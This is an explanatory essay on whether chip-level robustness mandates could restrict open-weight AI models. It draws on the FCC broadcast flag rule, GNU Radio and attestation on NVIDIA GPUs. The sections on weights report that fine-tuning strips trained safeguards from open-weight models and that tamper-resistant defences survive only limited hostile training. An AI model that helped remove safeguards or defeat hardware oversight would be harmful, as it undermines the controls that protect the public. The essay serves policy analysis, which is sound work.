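# Can hardware mandates bind open-weight AI models? The broadcast flag, GNU Radio and tamper-resistant chips

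## What is a robustness mandate, and what is an open-weight model?

A robustness mandate is a law or rule that requires the makers or sellers of a product to ensure that users cannot easily undo a legally required behaviour. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted one in November 2003 for digital television receivers, which were to obey a marker in the signal called the broadcast flag. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Some proposals for governing AI would build checks or limits into the chips that run these models. The question is whether a rule about chips can control such models when the owner of a machine can change its software.

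### Compliance and robustness

Mandates of this kind have two separate requirements. The compliance requirement is what the product must do, and the robustness requirement is how hard it must be for the user to make the product stop doing it.

Cheap cigarette lighters are subject to both compliance and robustness requirements. Under US rules, they must be hard for children younger than five to operate, and *Lighters Business Guidance*, from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, lists what that involves. The compliance requirements are that the mechanism must stop at least 85% of the children in a test from working the lighter, and must reset itself after each use. The mechanism must also be one that "cannot be easily overridden or undone", which is a robustness requirement. It is meant to stop adult buyers from disabling a mechanism they find a nuisance, whereas the 85% test checks that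 the mechanism stops young children.

The word "easily" matters too. Nobody expects a lighter to resist a patient adult with tools, so whoever drafts a robustness requirement has to choose which users the product must withstand. The FCC chose "ordinary users", as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, noted in its February 2004 comments on the rule. A modest standard does little harm for lighters, because an adult who removes the catch has changed only one lighter. It can do more harm for software, because one expert can remove the protection once and give the result to everybody else.

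### Security for the owner and security against the owner

The television rule applied to demodulators, the parts of receivers that turn radio signals back into data. GNU Radio, a free software project, had already published a program that did this on an ordinary PC with a fast analogue-to-digital converter. The MPAA, the film studios' trade association, saw no conflict between the rule and such software. It argued that many open source programs, such as firewalls, provide security.

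EFF replied that the studios had confused securing a PC for its owner with securing it against its owner (*Reply Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2004). The owner of a PC wants its firewall to work, so letting the owner read and rewrite the firewall's code does no harm. But when software restricts what viewers may do with a programme, the owner who can edit the code is the same person the restriction is meant to hold back.

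EFF illustrated the point with closed captions. GNU Radio's developers could add a caption decoder, and although they could not stop users from modifying it, no captioning rule required them to. Open source developers could also meet the compliance requirement by writing a demodulator that obeyed the broadcast flag, but they could not publish all of its source code and also prevent users from removing the code that obeyed the flag.

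A footnote in the same filing adds an exception, which is that open source software might resist tampering if the protection depended on a secret, such as an encryption key. Broadcast television had no such secret, because the signal was unencrypted and the methods of demodulating it were public. For AI, the footnote may matter more than the main argument. Published weights resemble the unencrypted broadcast because a program needs no key to read them. But a chip can hold a key that its owner never sees, and much of the dispute about AI chips is over whether a government can use that key to restrict someone who already has the weights.

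A federal appeals court struck down the broadcast flag rule in 2005, before it took effect and on grounds unrelated to GNU Radio, so the common claim that software defeated the flag needs checking. If the court ended the rule and software did not, there was never a test of free software against a robustness mandate in force, and the television case supports only a weaker prediction about AI chips.

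### Weights, inference and open release

A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs well, and inference is running the finished model to produce output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for download, and notes that only some of these models are fully open source. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), most frontier models called open source are released without their training data or training pipeline. Users don't need either of these to run the model.

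A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot take them back. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the Beijing group Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, point out that after release the developer can no longer monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a misuse to its source. Fixes reach only the downstream users who choose to install them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that hosting sites take down versions modified for harmful purposes, but this does not remove copies already on private disks.

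Users can also change the model itself. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can remove the refusals and other safeguards that the developer trained in. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that users can trivially switch off the protective tools that developers ship with the weights. The word "easily" causes the same trouble here, because, as Tse and colleagues observe, once one person has made a version without safeguards, that person can pass it on to many users who need no skill at fine-tuning.

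Researchers have tried to build robustness into the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering text on biological hazards out of the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as defences added after training did. It also reports that the best tamper-resistant methods for making a model forget something survive only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. These defences make an attack harder, but according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model.

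The *Singapore Consensus* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the proprietary frontier; the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February and using 2025 data, had put the gap at about a year. Serving or fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. A chip rule is appealing because the chips that run the biggest models at a useful speed come from a few manufacturers, whereas weights cost almost nothing to copy.

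### The software stack

Several layers of software sit between the weights and the chip, and the machine's owner has more control over some layers than others.

The application is the layer a person sees, such as a chat window with whatever content filters its author included. An owner can edit an open application or install a different one.

The inference program sits below it, loading the weights and doing the arithmetic. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) calls this an "inference engine" and defines it as standalone software that can load a transformer-based model (the design behind most current language models) and generate text with it. One of the most widely used is llama.cpp. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) traces it to March 2023, when the programmer Georgi Gerganov used his own library to run Meta's LLaMA models on a computer's central processor. Meta's official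 code had been designed for costly NVIDIA hardware. Llama.cpp is open source, so anyone may alter it, and popular tools such as Ollama and LM Studio rely on it. It still does not need a specialised chip. AMD's *What is llama.cpp?* lists acceleration by a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work, as optional. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* notes that the central processor can sometimes be faster than a GPU for small models on a home machine.

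The driver, the software through which the operating system sends work to the GPU, is partly open on NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA publishes the source code of the portion that runs inside the Linux kernel, under licences that permit modification, and gives advanced users instructions for building it. Blackwell and later chips work only with this open version. Outside the kernel, the user-mode driver and the runtime library of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for GPUs, are closed, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the security functions of NVIDIA's H100 chip. An owner can replace these files but does not have the source code needed to change them.

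Firmware is software that runs on small processors inside the GPU. NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* describes one of these, the GPU System Processor, which takes over the work of starting and managing the chip. Its firmware comes with the driver as files on the owner's disk. The owner can copy or delete those files but can't simply run an altered one, because NVIDIA signs the firmware and the chip checks the signature. Beneath the firmware are the circuits, which the manufacturer fixed when it made the chip.

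So the owner can change the application, the inference program and at least part of the driver, but not the firmware. A rule that applied only to software authors would act on the layers that owners can rewrite. A hardware-enabled mechanism, a function in the chip or its firmware that checks or limits how someone uses the chip, would act below those layers.

### How a chip can restrict its owner

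Current AI chips already contain the parts that such a mechanism would need. The first is a secret key. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into each H100 during manufacture. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only one security processor inside the GPU can read it, so even the chip's owner has no access to it.

Signed firmware is the second part. The manufacturer computes a hash of the firmware file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a private key. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips start. A dedicated security processor starts as soon as the power comes on, running code from memory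 that nobody can rewrite. It authenticates a first piece of firmware, which then authenticates and launches the main firmware. The security processor finishes starting up before the owner's driver loads, so an owner who rewrites the driver still has to give the chip firmware that NVIDIA signed.

The third part, remote attestation, lets a remote party find out what software a machine has loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes it as a signed measurement of the software present at launch. The hardware hashes that software and signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The remote party checks the signature, compares the hash with those it accepts, and decides whether to go ahead. The hash identifies the software but does not show whether it is good or bad.

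Both the idea and the objection to it are more than twenty years old. In *Trusted Computing*, an EFF analysis of plans to put attestation into PCs, Schoen (2003) warned that the design treated the owner as one more attacker. Owners could turn attestation off but could not make it report falsely, so a bank or website could refuse every customer who did not run its preferred browser. Schoen proposed an "Owner Override", which would let a person physically present at the machine issue an attestation that did not match its real state. Attestation would still reveal viruses, because a virus could not trigger the override. A regulator of AI chips could hardly accept this remedy, because the regulator would be relying on the same attestations that some owners would want to falsify.

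Today's chips have these functions because customers who rent GPUs in somebody else's data centre want to keep their data and models from the people who run it. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, the subject of the H100 study, serves that purpose. This is decent evidence that manufacturers can build hardware that resists, within limits, the person who possesses it. Gu and colleagues note that the design does not try to withstand an attacker who opens the chip package and probes the inside, though they consider such an attack difficult and likely to ruin the chip. They also found the system hard to inspect. NVIDIA credited one internal processor with producing the attestation in a talk and another in its patents, and the researchers could not settle the exact details from outside. Anyone who relies on such a chip, including a government, therefore has to trust much of what the manufacturer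 says about it.

Attestation also doesn't prevent anything by itself. Schoen pointed out that trusted computing hardware doesn't stop people from running the software they choose, and that without programs written to use it, such a PC is just an ordinary PC. The pressure comes from a remote party that can withhold something the owner wants, such as a web page, a service or the key to an encrypted file. Someone who runs downloaded weights on a private machine needs nothing like that from anyone. To restrict that person, the chip itself would have to block the computation, which is a much larger requirement than reporting what it has loaded.

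## What did the FCC's broadcast flag rule require?

The broadcast flag rule required new digital television receivers to check each programme for the flag and keep flagged programmes off unprotected digital outputs. Manufacturers also had to build in these protections so that an ordinary user could not undo them. The FCC set out both requirements in *Digital Broadcast Content Protection*, an order of 4 November 2003, and gave manufacturers until 1 July 2005 to comply.

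US television was then moving from analogue to digital, and film studios and broadcasters told the FCC that without protection their most valuable programmes would move to pay services. The FCC conceded that mass copying of high-definition programmes was not imminent. *Implications of the Broadcast Flag* (2003), a primer from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), put an hour of high-definition television at about 8.5 gigabytes, which would have taken around 14 hours to download over a typical home connection. But the FCC expected connections to get faster and wanted a rule in place before many more people bought receivers that ignored the flag.

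The FCC wanted the rule to stop "indiscriminate redistribution" of programmes over the internet, a narrower aim than copy protection. Viewers could still record programmes and use the recordings at home.

### A flagged programme inside a receiver

The flag is a short run of bits in the data that accompanies a digital broadcast. CDT describes it as either on or off, with no effect on the picture or sound. Broadcasters could choose whether to send it, and the FCC declined to exclude news or out-of-copyright programmes. Two of the five commissioners, Michael Copps and Jonathan Adelstein, dissented from that part of the decision.

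When a station broadcasts a flagged film, the signal reaches the receiver's demodulator. The rule defined a demodulator by its function, as a component, or set of components, designed to demodulate any of four named types of signal and so produce a data stream for digital television reception. Another component, the transport stream processor, can then look for the flag in two tables: the event information table, which lists programmes, and the program map table, which shows which parts of the stream belong to which programme.

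Until the receiver has checked at least one of these tables for the flag, the film is "unscreened content". If the receiver finds the flag, the film becomes "marked content". If it finds no flag, the rule imposes no restrictions on the film. Without the unscreened category, a manufacturer could have built a receiver that never checked for the flag and so never had any marked content to protect.

A receiver could send marked content only:

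- to an analogue output, with no limit on quality;
- to a modulated output, as a new television signal, provided the flag stayed in both tables;
- to a digital output guarded by a protection technology that the FCC had approved;
- to another product, if the receiver kept sole control over access to the film there, for instance through encryption;
- to a recorder, using an approved recording method;
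- from a computer to an unprotected monitor socket of the DVI type, at no more than 350,000 pixels a frame and 30 frames a second.

The pixel limit allowed a picture of 720 by 480 pixels, about a sixth of the roughly two million in a full high-definition frame. The MPAA had offered this exception so that older computers and displays would keep working. The list for unscreened content was almost the same, but it also let a receiver pass the unaltered stream to a separate product in the home, which would then do the checking. Digital recordings had to use an approved method or be playable only through the device that made them.

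Most of the practical effect would have come from the approved technologies. One candidate, DTCP, checks that the receiving device also uses DTCP, then encrypts the stream sent to it. A viewer could make any number of copies, but only other DTCP devices could play them, and DTCP would not send them over the internet. As CDT explains, the licences for the approved technologies would bind the makers of recorders and handheld players that might receive a flagged film but that the FCC did not regulate directly. A disc recorded on a compliant machine would not play on an older DVD player. The FCC knew this and thought the inconvenience was justified.

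The power to approve technologies was therefore valuable, and the MPAA's scheme would have given much of it to the studios. Under one route, a technology would have qualified if three major studios or broadcast groups, including at least two studios, used or accepted it. The FCC did not want one industry to have that much control, so it set up an interim procedure in which it made the decisions itself. The FCC's *Brief for Respondents*, filed when library groups and others challenged the rule in court, records that the agency had approved 13 output and recording technologies by August 2004.

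### The ordinary-user standard

The FCC's short robustness rule, codified as *Robustness requirements for covered demodulator products* (2005), required manufacturers to implement the protections by a reasonable method, so that "an ordinary user using generally-available tools" could not defeat them. A note defined these as tools widely available at a reasonable price, including screwdrivers, jumpers (small connectors that bridge two electrical contacts), clips and soldering irons.

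The note also counted more specialised equipment as generally available, including EEPROM readers and writers, which copy or replace the contents of a memory chip. Debuggers, which let a person watch and interrupt a program as it runs, and decompilers, which turn a finished program back into something like its source code, were on the list too. This makes the standard harder to interpret, because people who can use a decompiler well are not ordinary users in most senses of the phrase. None of the rule's 18 definitions covered "ordinary user". Perhaps a product would have failed if somebody with no training could defeat it by following simple steps with one of these tools, but the FCC never had to decide a case.

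Under the note, devices and technologies "designed and made available for the specific purpose" of getting around the protection did not count against a receiver. Suppose an expert had published a program that automatically disabled the flag check in one model of receiver. An ordinary user could have run it with no skill, but because the program was a purpose-built bypass, the receiver would still have met the standard on the text of the rule. This was fair to manufacturers, who cannot control what strangers publish. But the standard left out the way most ordinary users would be likely to defeat a protection, which is by using somebody else's work.

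The FCC did provide a remedy for the output technologies. If someone broke an approved technology, anyone could petition to revoke its approval, but the petitioner had to show how far the damage went and why other measures would not repair it.

### The standard that the MPAA wanted

The MPAA had asked for much more. With five electronics and computer companies known as 5C, it filed a Joint Proposal with detailed robustness rules. These covered how receivers were built, which paths content could take inside them, which manufacturing techniques would frustrate tampering, and what a manufacturer must do if a secure product became insecure. The FCC summed this up as "a high or expert level of robustness".

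*Requirements for the Protection of Unencrypted Digital Terrestrial Broadcast Content* (2002), a discussion draft from the industry talks that preceded the Joint Proposal, illustrates such rules. Under this draft, a receiver could have no switch, jumper or service menu that would defeat the protection, and no circuit trace that a user could cut to the same effect. Software had to disguise how it worked and check itself for changes, using signed code at a minimum, and an unauthorised change was supposed to make it stop giving access to the unencrypted programme. Hardware had to be built so that anyone who removed or reprogrammed a protective part would seriously risk leaving the set unable to receive television, and the draft suggested using solder or epoxy for this.

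The industry's draft also set two levels of protection. The first, aimed at amateurs, listed tools from screwdrivers to decompilers, and the FCC later adopted almost the same list. The second required that people with professional equipment, such as logic analysers and chip disassembly systems, be able to defeat the protection "only with difficulty". The FCC dropped this second level, along with the draft's detailed instructions on construction.

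Several groups had objected to the expert standard. Some said it would make PCs and television equipment harder to use together and would impede software development, especially of open source software. The IT Coalition, which represented computer companies, proposed that the rule require protection against ordinary users, not experts. The FCC agreed, and it took its main argument from the MPAA. Critics had said the flag was easy to beat, and the MPAA had answered that somebody who hacked a receiver would disable the protection only in "that single device". It said that most consumers would not bother, and that it makes sense to lock a door even though some burglars can pick locks. The FCC replied, in effect, that a measure with such modest aims did not need expert-level protection. It called the ordinary-user standard a floor that manufacturers could exceed, and it let them decide how to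 meet it.

This is a good argument against the MPAA, which could hardly claim both that individual hacks did not matter and that every set must resist them. It describes the risk less well, because an expert who alters a receiver's software can share the change. Even if nobody shares it, one person with an altered receiver can put a film on the internet for people who have never altered anything. CDT found that studios disagreed about the goal. Some wanted to prevent even one perfect copy from leaking, because one was enough to supply millions of people, while others wanted only to make copying inconvenient for most viewers. An ordinary-user standard makes sense only for the second goal, which CDT thought was much more achievable.

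### Who had to obey

The rule placed duties on the companies that made, imported or sold receivers. It did not forbid viewers to alter their televisions or to keep using a set that ignored the flag. Nobody could sell a new receiver that failed the compliance or robustness requirements, but the rule exempted products made before it, receivers made in the United States solely for export, and resales of products that had complied when first sold. Read literally, the resale exemption would have covered a set that its owner had since altered.

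Bare demodulators were harder to regulate because a chip on its own has no outputs, and its treatment of a flagged film depends on the product somebody later builds around it. The FCC therefore allowed a manufacturer or importer to sell a demodulator that was not yet part of a compliant product only to a buyer who had promised, in a public filing with the FCC, to resell it only inside a compliant product or to somebody who had made the same promise. Breaking the promise counted as breaking the rule, so the FCC could act against a reseller or assembler that it might otherwise have struggled to reach.

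Under the rule text, a buyer who filed a commitment had to be a genuine commercial reseller (a term that included assemblers), a licensed digital broadcaster, or a company such as a cable operator that retransmitted broadcasts. A hobbyist who wanted one chip for a home project fit none of these descriptions. It was also unclear how the rule would affect laboratory equipment. TV Technology's *The Impact of the FCC's Broadcast Flag on Demodulation* called it surprising that the order had no specific exemption for professional demodulators or test equipment, which do the same job as a consumer's receiver and so met the same definition.

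The FCC relied on complaints to enforce the robustness requirement. A studio that thought a product was too easy to defeat could complain to the FCC, which would then consider whether the product met the requirement. The order does not give a worked example of a product that would pass or fail.

### Personal computers and tuner cards

The FCC decided not to exempt personal computers. The duties applied to any device with a tuner that could receive over-the-air television, whether it was sold as a television or a computer. The FCC thought that treating the two differently would create arbitrary distinctions that would undo the whole scheme. The FCC (2003) explained in its press release that a computer without a built-in digital tuner did not have to comply. This left out most PCs of the time, but the duties applied once someone sold a tuner to go inside one.

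Such tuners usually came as add-in cards. The card demodulates the signal and sends the stream to software on the same computer, which decodes and displays it. The stream travels over a bus, the set of connections between the card and the rest of the machine. Standard expansion buses let owners plug in whatever they like, including a device that captures the stream. The rule therefore prohibited cards from sending a programme "in unencrypted, compressed form" over what it called a user accessible bus, such as PCI, the usual expansion slot in a desktop PC. The card had to use either an approved output technology or another method that met the ordinary-user standard.

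The word "compressed" mattered because a compressed film is small enough to store and send. Once the computer decodes it for display, the data becomes far larger, which is why CDT described uncompressed video as unwieldy. So the rule focused on compressed video, the most useful form to copy.

If a card encrypted the stream, a program on the computer had to decrypt it. If that program or another separate product was going to check for the flag itself, its manufacturer had to file a written commitment that it would meet the same compliance and robustness requirements as a complete receiver. The rule did not count a computer's memory and processor buses as user accessible, on the basis that they gave end users no access to content in a usable form. But a debugger can read a program's memory, and the rule listed debuggers among generally available tools. The program's developer would therefore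 have had to hide the decrypted stream and the key well enough to defeat an ordinary user with a debugger.

A PC therefore needed protection at more points than a television set, and much of it had to be in software. The FCC said it had written the robustness requirement with these differences in mind. It therefore set one general standard for both sealed televisions and PCs, and let each manufacturer decide what counted as a reasonable method for its own product.

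### Why the FCC left the signal unencrypted

Many of these complications came from the decision to broadcast the signal unencrypted. Some companies had urged the FCC to have stations encrypt it. According to Next TV's *Critics slam broadcasters' DTV copy-protection plan*, they included the IT Coalition, whose members Apple, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Motorola preferred encryption to the flag. Encryption would protect a film from the moment it left the transmitter, and a receiver without the key could not display it.

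The FCC accepted that encrypting broadcasts was generally more secure than using the flag, and even the content owners did not dispute that encryption would work. But the FCC objected that existing receivers could not decrypt anything, so encryption would make them obsolete and their owners would have to buy new sets or extra equipment. It also expected a delay, because it would have to choose an encryption system, and estimates of the time needed to develop and approve one ranged from the near term to several years. Meanwhile, people would keep buying receivers that could not decrypt the eventual signal, which would add to the number of obsolete sets. Encryption would also not stop anyone from recording the analogue output of a receiver that had lawfully decrypted a broadcast. The FCC found no evidence that the extra security would justify the cost to consumers.

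Encryption would have hurt owners of existing receivers. CDT reports an industry count of about 700,000 receivers manufactured by the middle of 2003, fewer than half of which were probably used for broadcast reception. Supporters of encryption pointed out that this was tiny beside the 40 million DVD players in American homes, which the flag itself might make less useful. This was a fair point, but it would weaken every year as more receivers were sold. Free television had also long been open to anyone with an aerial, and some people involved in the debate thought that encrypting it was politically impossible.

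When a signal is encrypted, a manufacturer needs a key to build a working receiver, and whoever controls the keys can refuse one to a manufacturer that will not accept conditions. Nobody has that power over an unencrypted signal. A receiver that ignores the flag shows the same picture as one that obeys it, and is more useful to its owner. Because broadcasts were left unencrypted, the law had to impose the conditions on every manufacturer. The FCC acknowledged this when it called receivers' "ubiquitous ability" to respond to the flag the keystone of the system. In the trade press, TV Technology's *The interactive PDNE* argued that only encryption, with tight control over the devices that could decrypt, would reliably protect digital broadcasts, though it accepted that this would make every receiver already sold obsolete.

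### The known gaps and the "speed bump"

Before the FCC adopted the rule, critics gave it a list of ways around the flag, and the order repeats them. One was the analogue output, which any compliant receiver could have. A viewer could play a flagged film through it at high quality and convert the result back into an unprotected digital file. Engineers called this the "analog hole". Another gap was older receivers, which would ignore the flag for as long as they worked. Critics also warned that people with some technical skill could produce non-compliant demodulators, in hardware or software, "with relative ease".

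The FCC did not dispute any of these points. It answered that cable and satellite television had the same analogue problem and that industry groups were working on it, although no solution was close. It argued that there were still few enough older receivers for studios to tolerate, and that it should act quickly before there were too many. Some manufacturers had already said they hoped to build flag recognition into their 2004 models, a year early. The FCC offered no such remedy for home-made demodulators, only the general argument that no protection is perfect and that an imperfect one can still be worth having.

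The FCC borrowed the MPAA's phrase and called the flag a "speed bump", meaning that some people would get past it but most would not try. In its view, "individual acts of circumvention" did not necessarily make a whole system worthless. It pointed to DVDs as evidence. People had already broken CSS, the system that protected films on DVD, and software to remove it was freely available online, yet studios kept releasing DVDs. The FCC cited a letter on behalf of the IT Coalition that put the studios' 2002 revenue from selling and renting CSS-protected discs at a record $11.6 billion, compared with $9.3 billion at the box office.

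The DVD figures are evidence that studios will keep selling through a channel after somebody has broken its protection, but they are much weaker evidence that the protection limited copying. Films were slow to download in 2002, and many people may have bought discs because they were convenient and cheap. There was no comparable format without CSS, so the figures cannot separate these effects from the effect of the protection. The FCC also passed over a technical difference. CSS encrypted the film, so manufacturers of DVD players had to obtain keys, and software that defeated CSS had to break the encryption. The broadcast flag did not encrypt the signal, so a demodulator could ignore the flag without breaking any protection.

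Still, the comparison suited the FCC's purpose better than it might seem. The FCC's aim was to keep studios supplying good programmes to free television, not to minimise copying, so a leaky protection would do if it reassured them. But the record contained little evidence that studios would have withheld their programmes without the flag. The IT Coalition had observed that the networks' autumn 2002 schedule was already full of digital programmes. CDT noted that Viacom, one of the companies that had threatened to hold back high-quality broadcasts, had withdrawn the threat. Adelstein, who supported the flag in principle, complained that his colleagues had set up no way to check whether the rule was achieving its goal.

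EFF had asked the FCC to exempt software demodulators from the rule so that open source developers could keep working on them. The FCC had been promoting software-defined radio, the approach that GNU Radio takes, but in its order it neither granted the exemption nor explained how open source software could meet the robustness requirement. Instead, it asked for further comments on how the flag and open source software would affect each other, with replies due by 13 February 2004.

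## Did GNU Radio defeat the broadcast flag rule?

GNU Radio did not defeat the broadcast flag rule. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on 6 May 2005, eight weeks before manufacturers had to comply, because Congress had never given the FCC the power to make it. GNU Radio played no part in the court's reasoning. By then its developers had shown that a PC could receive digital television using software that anyone may change, though the software needed about 40 hours to receive and decode a one-hour programme. The FCC had not settled whether its rule covered such software.

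### A television receiver made of software

The FCC knew about GNU Radio before it adopted the rule. EFF's *FNPRM Comments* (2004) record that Eric Blossom, the engineer who led GNU Radio, presented the project to a technical advisory committee at the agency on 4 December 2002, eleven months before the order. Blossom's *GNU Radio* (2002), a set of slides, lists a "fully functional" receiver for ATSC, the US digital television standard, among the things the project could already do. The code was free to download from sites around the world.

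In his slides, Blossom also objected that a single non-compliant receiver would compromise the entire broadcast flag system, and that no open source software could meet the robustness requirements. He advised regulators to drop bans on receivers, which he said had never worked, and told anyone who wanted to keep a transmission private to encrypt it.

The best-known demonstration took place on 15 February 2003. GNU Radio's *HDTV Snapshots* reports that the developers captured an episode of *Law and Order* between 8 and 9 p.m. from KSBW-DT, a station in Salinas, California.

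The hardware did little of the processing. In such a receiver, a tuner picks out one channel and shifts it to a frequency low enough to digitise. TV Technology's *ATSC receivers via software* reports that another GNU Radio receiver used a cable modem's tuner module, with its output at 5.75 MHz. A television channel is 6 MHz wide, so a channel centred there would reach up to 8.75 MHz. A converter that takes 20 million samples a second is fast enough, because it can capture frequencies up to 10 MHz.

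The developers' converter card ran at that speed, and a program wrote the samples to disk as they arrived. Even at one byte a sample, an hour of television would fill 72 gigabytes.

Everything else happened afterwards in software. A program called atsc_rx read the samples from disk and demodulated them, recovering the symbols that the station had sent. According to *ATSC*, GNU Radio's current documentation, a station sends 10.76 million symbols a second. Each symbol has one of eight levels and so carries three bits, two from the programme and a redundant one that helps the receiver correct errors. The gross rate is 32 megabits a second, of which 19.39 megabits are usable data after further error correction.

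The broadcast was unencrypted, so the output was a standard MPEG stream, which the developers played in Xine, a free video player. They published several frames and noted that the colours looked too dark.

### Forty hours for a one-hour programme

In *pcHDTV HD-3000 card is shipping; easy HDTV*, a November 2004 message to the GNU Radio mailing list, John Gilmore said that capturing and decoding a show with GNU Radio took about 40 times as long as the show itself. Gilmore, a co-founder of EFF who backed the project, called it "not a practical way to watch HDTV". He said the developers could speed it up in various ways but had been busy with other things, including the project's own radio hardware.

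Spreading the work over several computers would have been difficult. When somebody suggested this in September 2003, Blossom replied with the data rates, which *Software HDTV* (Schoen, 2003) quotes. Even after recovering the symbol timing, the program was handling about 43 megabytes a second. That is roughly 344 megabits, more than three times the capacity of the 100-megabit office networks common then. Schoen added that a viewer would also need to decode the MPEG video. When he tried this with an unoptimised decoder on a machine from around 2000, the machine could not keep up.

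If computers double in speed every 18 months, software that runs 40 times too slowly needs about 5.3 doublings, or about eight years, to reach real time. Counted from Gilmore's message, that would put real-time software reception in roughly late 2012.

It took somewhat longer. In April 2010 a student team at Auburn University was still asking the mailing list how close to real time the software could get (Branch 2010, in *ATSC receiving/demodulation/decoding*). The developers later reworked the receiver. They began moving it into a new television module in May 2014 (Corgan 2014, in *dtv*), and that change reached GNU Radio's main code in July.

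*RFNoC & Vivado HLS Challenge Team Rabbit Ears* (Valenzuela Lanez, Sundramurthy and Khodamoradi, 2017) reports, citing Corgan's work from 2014, that real-time playback was possible on high-performance computers but not on most ordinary ones. *ATSC Transmitter*, by a developer who posts as drmpeg, likewise says that real-time decoding needs a high-end processor.

So the fastest computers could handle real-time reception about ten years after Gilmore's message, but most home computers still could not in 2017. Valenzuela Lanez and his colleagues found that error correction took the most processing time. When they moved the heaviest steps to a programmable chip, they got a playable picture, but with five to ten times the delay of the software version. GNU Radio's current documentation still warns that real-time reception may not be possible and suggests that users try it.

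This is slower than the doubling rule predicts, though the comparison is loose. The 2004 program was not optimised, so better code could have closed part of the gap without faster computers. There was also little reason to write that code, because anyone who wanted unrestricted recordings could buy a $190 tuner card, the pcHDTV HD-3000. It received digital television in hardware, worked with free recording software and ignored the broadcast flag. Gilmore's message announced that the card had gone on sale, and he recommended it over GNU Radio for watching television. If the rule had survived, the card's manufacturer would have had to stop making it in July 2005.

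### Did the rule cover a program?

The FCC's November 2003 order left GNU Radio's legal position unclear. It defined a demodulator as "a component, or set of components" designed to demodulate signals. According to EFF, the MPAA and its allies had proposed a definition that expressly included software, but the FCC did not adopt that wording.

EFF argued that this left GNU Radio outside the rule because a program was not a component, and nobody had designed the components it ran on, the PC and the high-speed converter, to demodulate television. The MPAA told the FCC that the rule as written already covered software demodulators on general-purpose hardware. EFF reported the MPAA's position in its reply comments of March 2004 and asked the FCC to settle the matter. EFF had reason to ask, since it had itself said only that the rule "appeared" to exclude such software.

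The missing word was good evidence for EFF. The FCC received a draft that named software and adopted a text that did not, which suggests the omission was deliberate. But the FCC did not explain it, and other parts of the order favour the MPAA. The FCC referred to "hardware or software demodulators" when it listed the flag's weaknesses, so it was evidently willing to call a program a demodulator. It also recorded EFF's earlier request to exclude software from the rule, and did not reply that software was already excluded.

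The phrase "set of components" is another problem for EFF. Suppose a shop had sold a PC with a tuner, a fast converter and GNU Radio's television program already installed. Each piece of hardware had other uses, but the shop would have combined them to receive television. The FCC could plausibly have treated that PC as a demodulator even if it did not regulate the downloadable program.

The rule also left unclear what counted as selling or distributing a demodulator. It applied to sale or distribution "in interstate commerce", and publishing free code on a website might have qualified. Compiling that code and using it at home would not have, so a viewer who ran GNU Radio privately would probably not have broken the rule under either side's reading. The rule exempted products made before it, but did not specify whether a copy of the program's 2002 version downloaded in 2006 was an old product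 or a new one, because the FCC had written the exemption for television sets.

The FCC seems never to have ruled on any of this. It asked for comments on open source software and received them in early 2004. That November Gilmore, an opponent of the rule, said the agency had delayed rules that would outlaw GNU Radio because it knew it was "on shaky ground there", but he was guessing at its motive. The court's May 2005 opinion, which struck down the broadcast flag rule, mentions the request for comments but reports no outcome. The Congressional Research Service's January 2007 summary for Congress, *Copyright Protection of Digital Television*, records no decision about software either.

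### Could open code have complied?

If the MPAA was right that the rule covered GNU Radio, its developers would have had to add a check for the flag and stop the software from saving flagged broadcasts as ordinary files. The February 2003 demonstration produced a file that any video player could open, which the rule would have forbidden for a flagged broadcast.

GNU Radio's developers could have written all of this, but anyone with the published source code could have removed it, as EFF had pointed out. Encrypting the recordings would not have helped, because users could also have changed the code that handled the key. The developers could not treat such changes as misuse, because they released the source code for people to modify.

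EFF concluded that the robustness requirement would probably make projects like GNU Radio "per se unlawful", meaning unlawful by their nature, regardless of how they behaved. Most television viewers cannot edit signal-processing code, but EFF argued that the ordinary-user standard would probably not protect GNU Radio because its own ordinary users were unusual. Most of them began by downloading the source and compiling it themselves, and many were developers.

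Whether GNU Radio could have passed depends on whom the FCC meant by "an ordinary user". If it meant an ordinary viewer, a version of GNU Radio that obeyed the flag might have passed. An altered copy that somebody else published might then have counted as a purpose-built bypass, which the rule did not hold against the original product. If it meant an ordinary user of the product in question, GNU Radio would have failed.

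The FCC seems more likely to have adopted EFF's reading than to have rejected it. The rule required products to withstand users who could reconstruct source code with a decompiler, so it would have been odd to accept a product whose developers handed the source code out. But the FCC had deliberately chosen a low standard, and "per se unlawful" was a prediction by a group that opposed the rule.

A company could not easily have solved the problem by selling a locked version of GNU Radio. According to TV Technology, people may share and modify the project's code but may not use it to make proprietary versions. Developers would have had to either start again with closed software to comply, or keep publishing and rely on EFF's argument that the rule did not apply to them. EFF also objected on free-speech grounds to any rule that stopped them from publishing.

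### The court's decision

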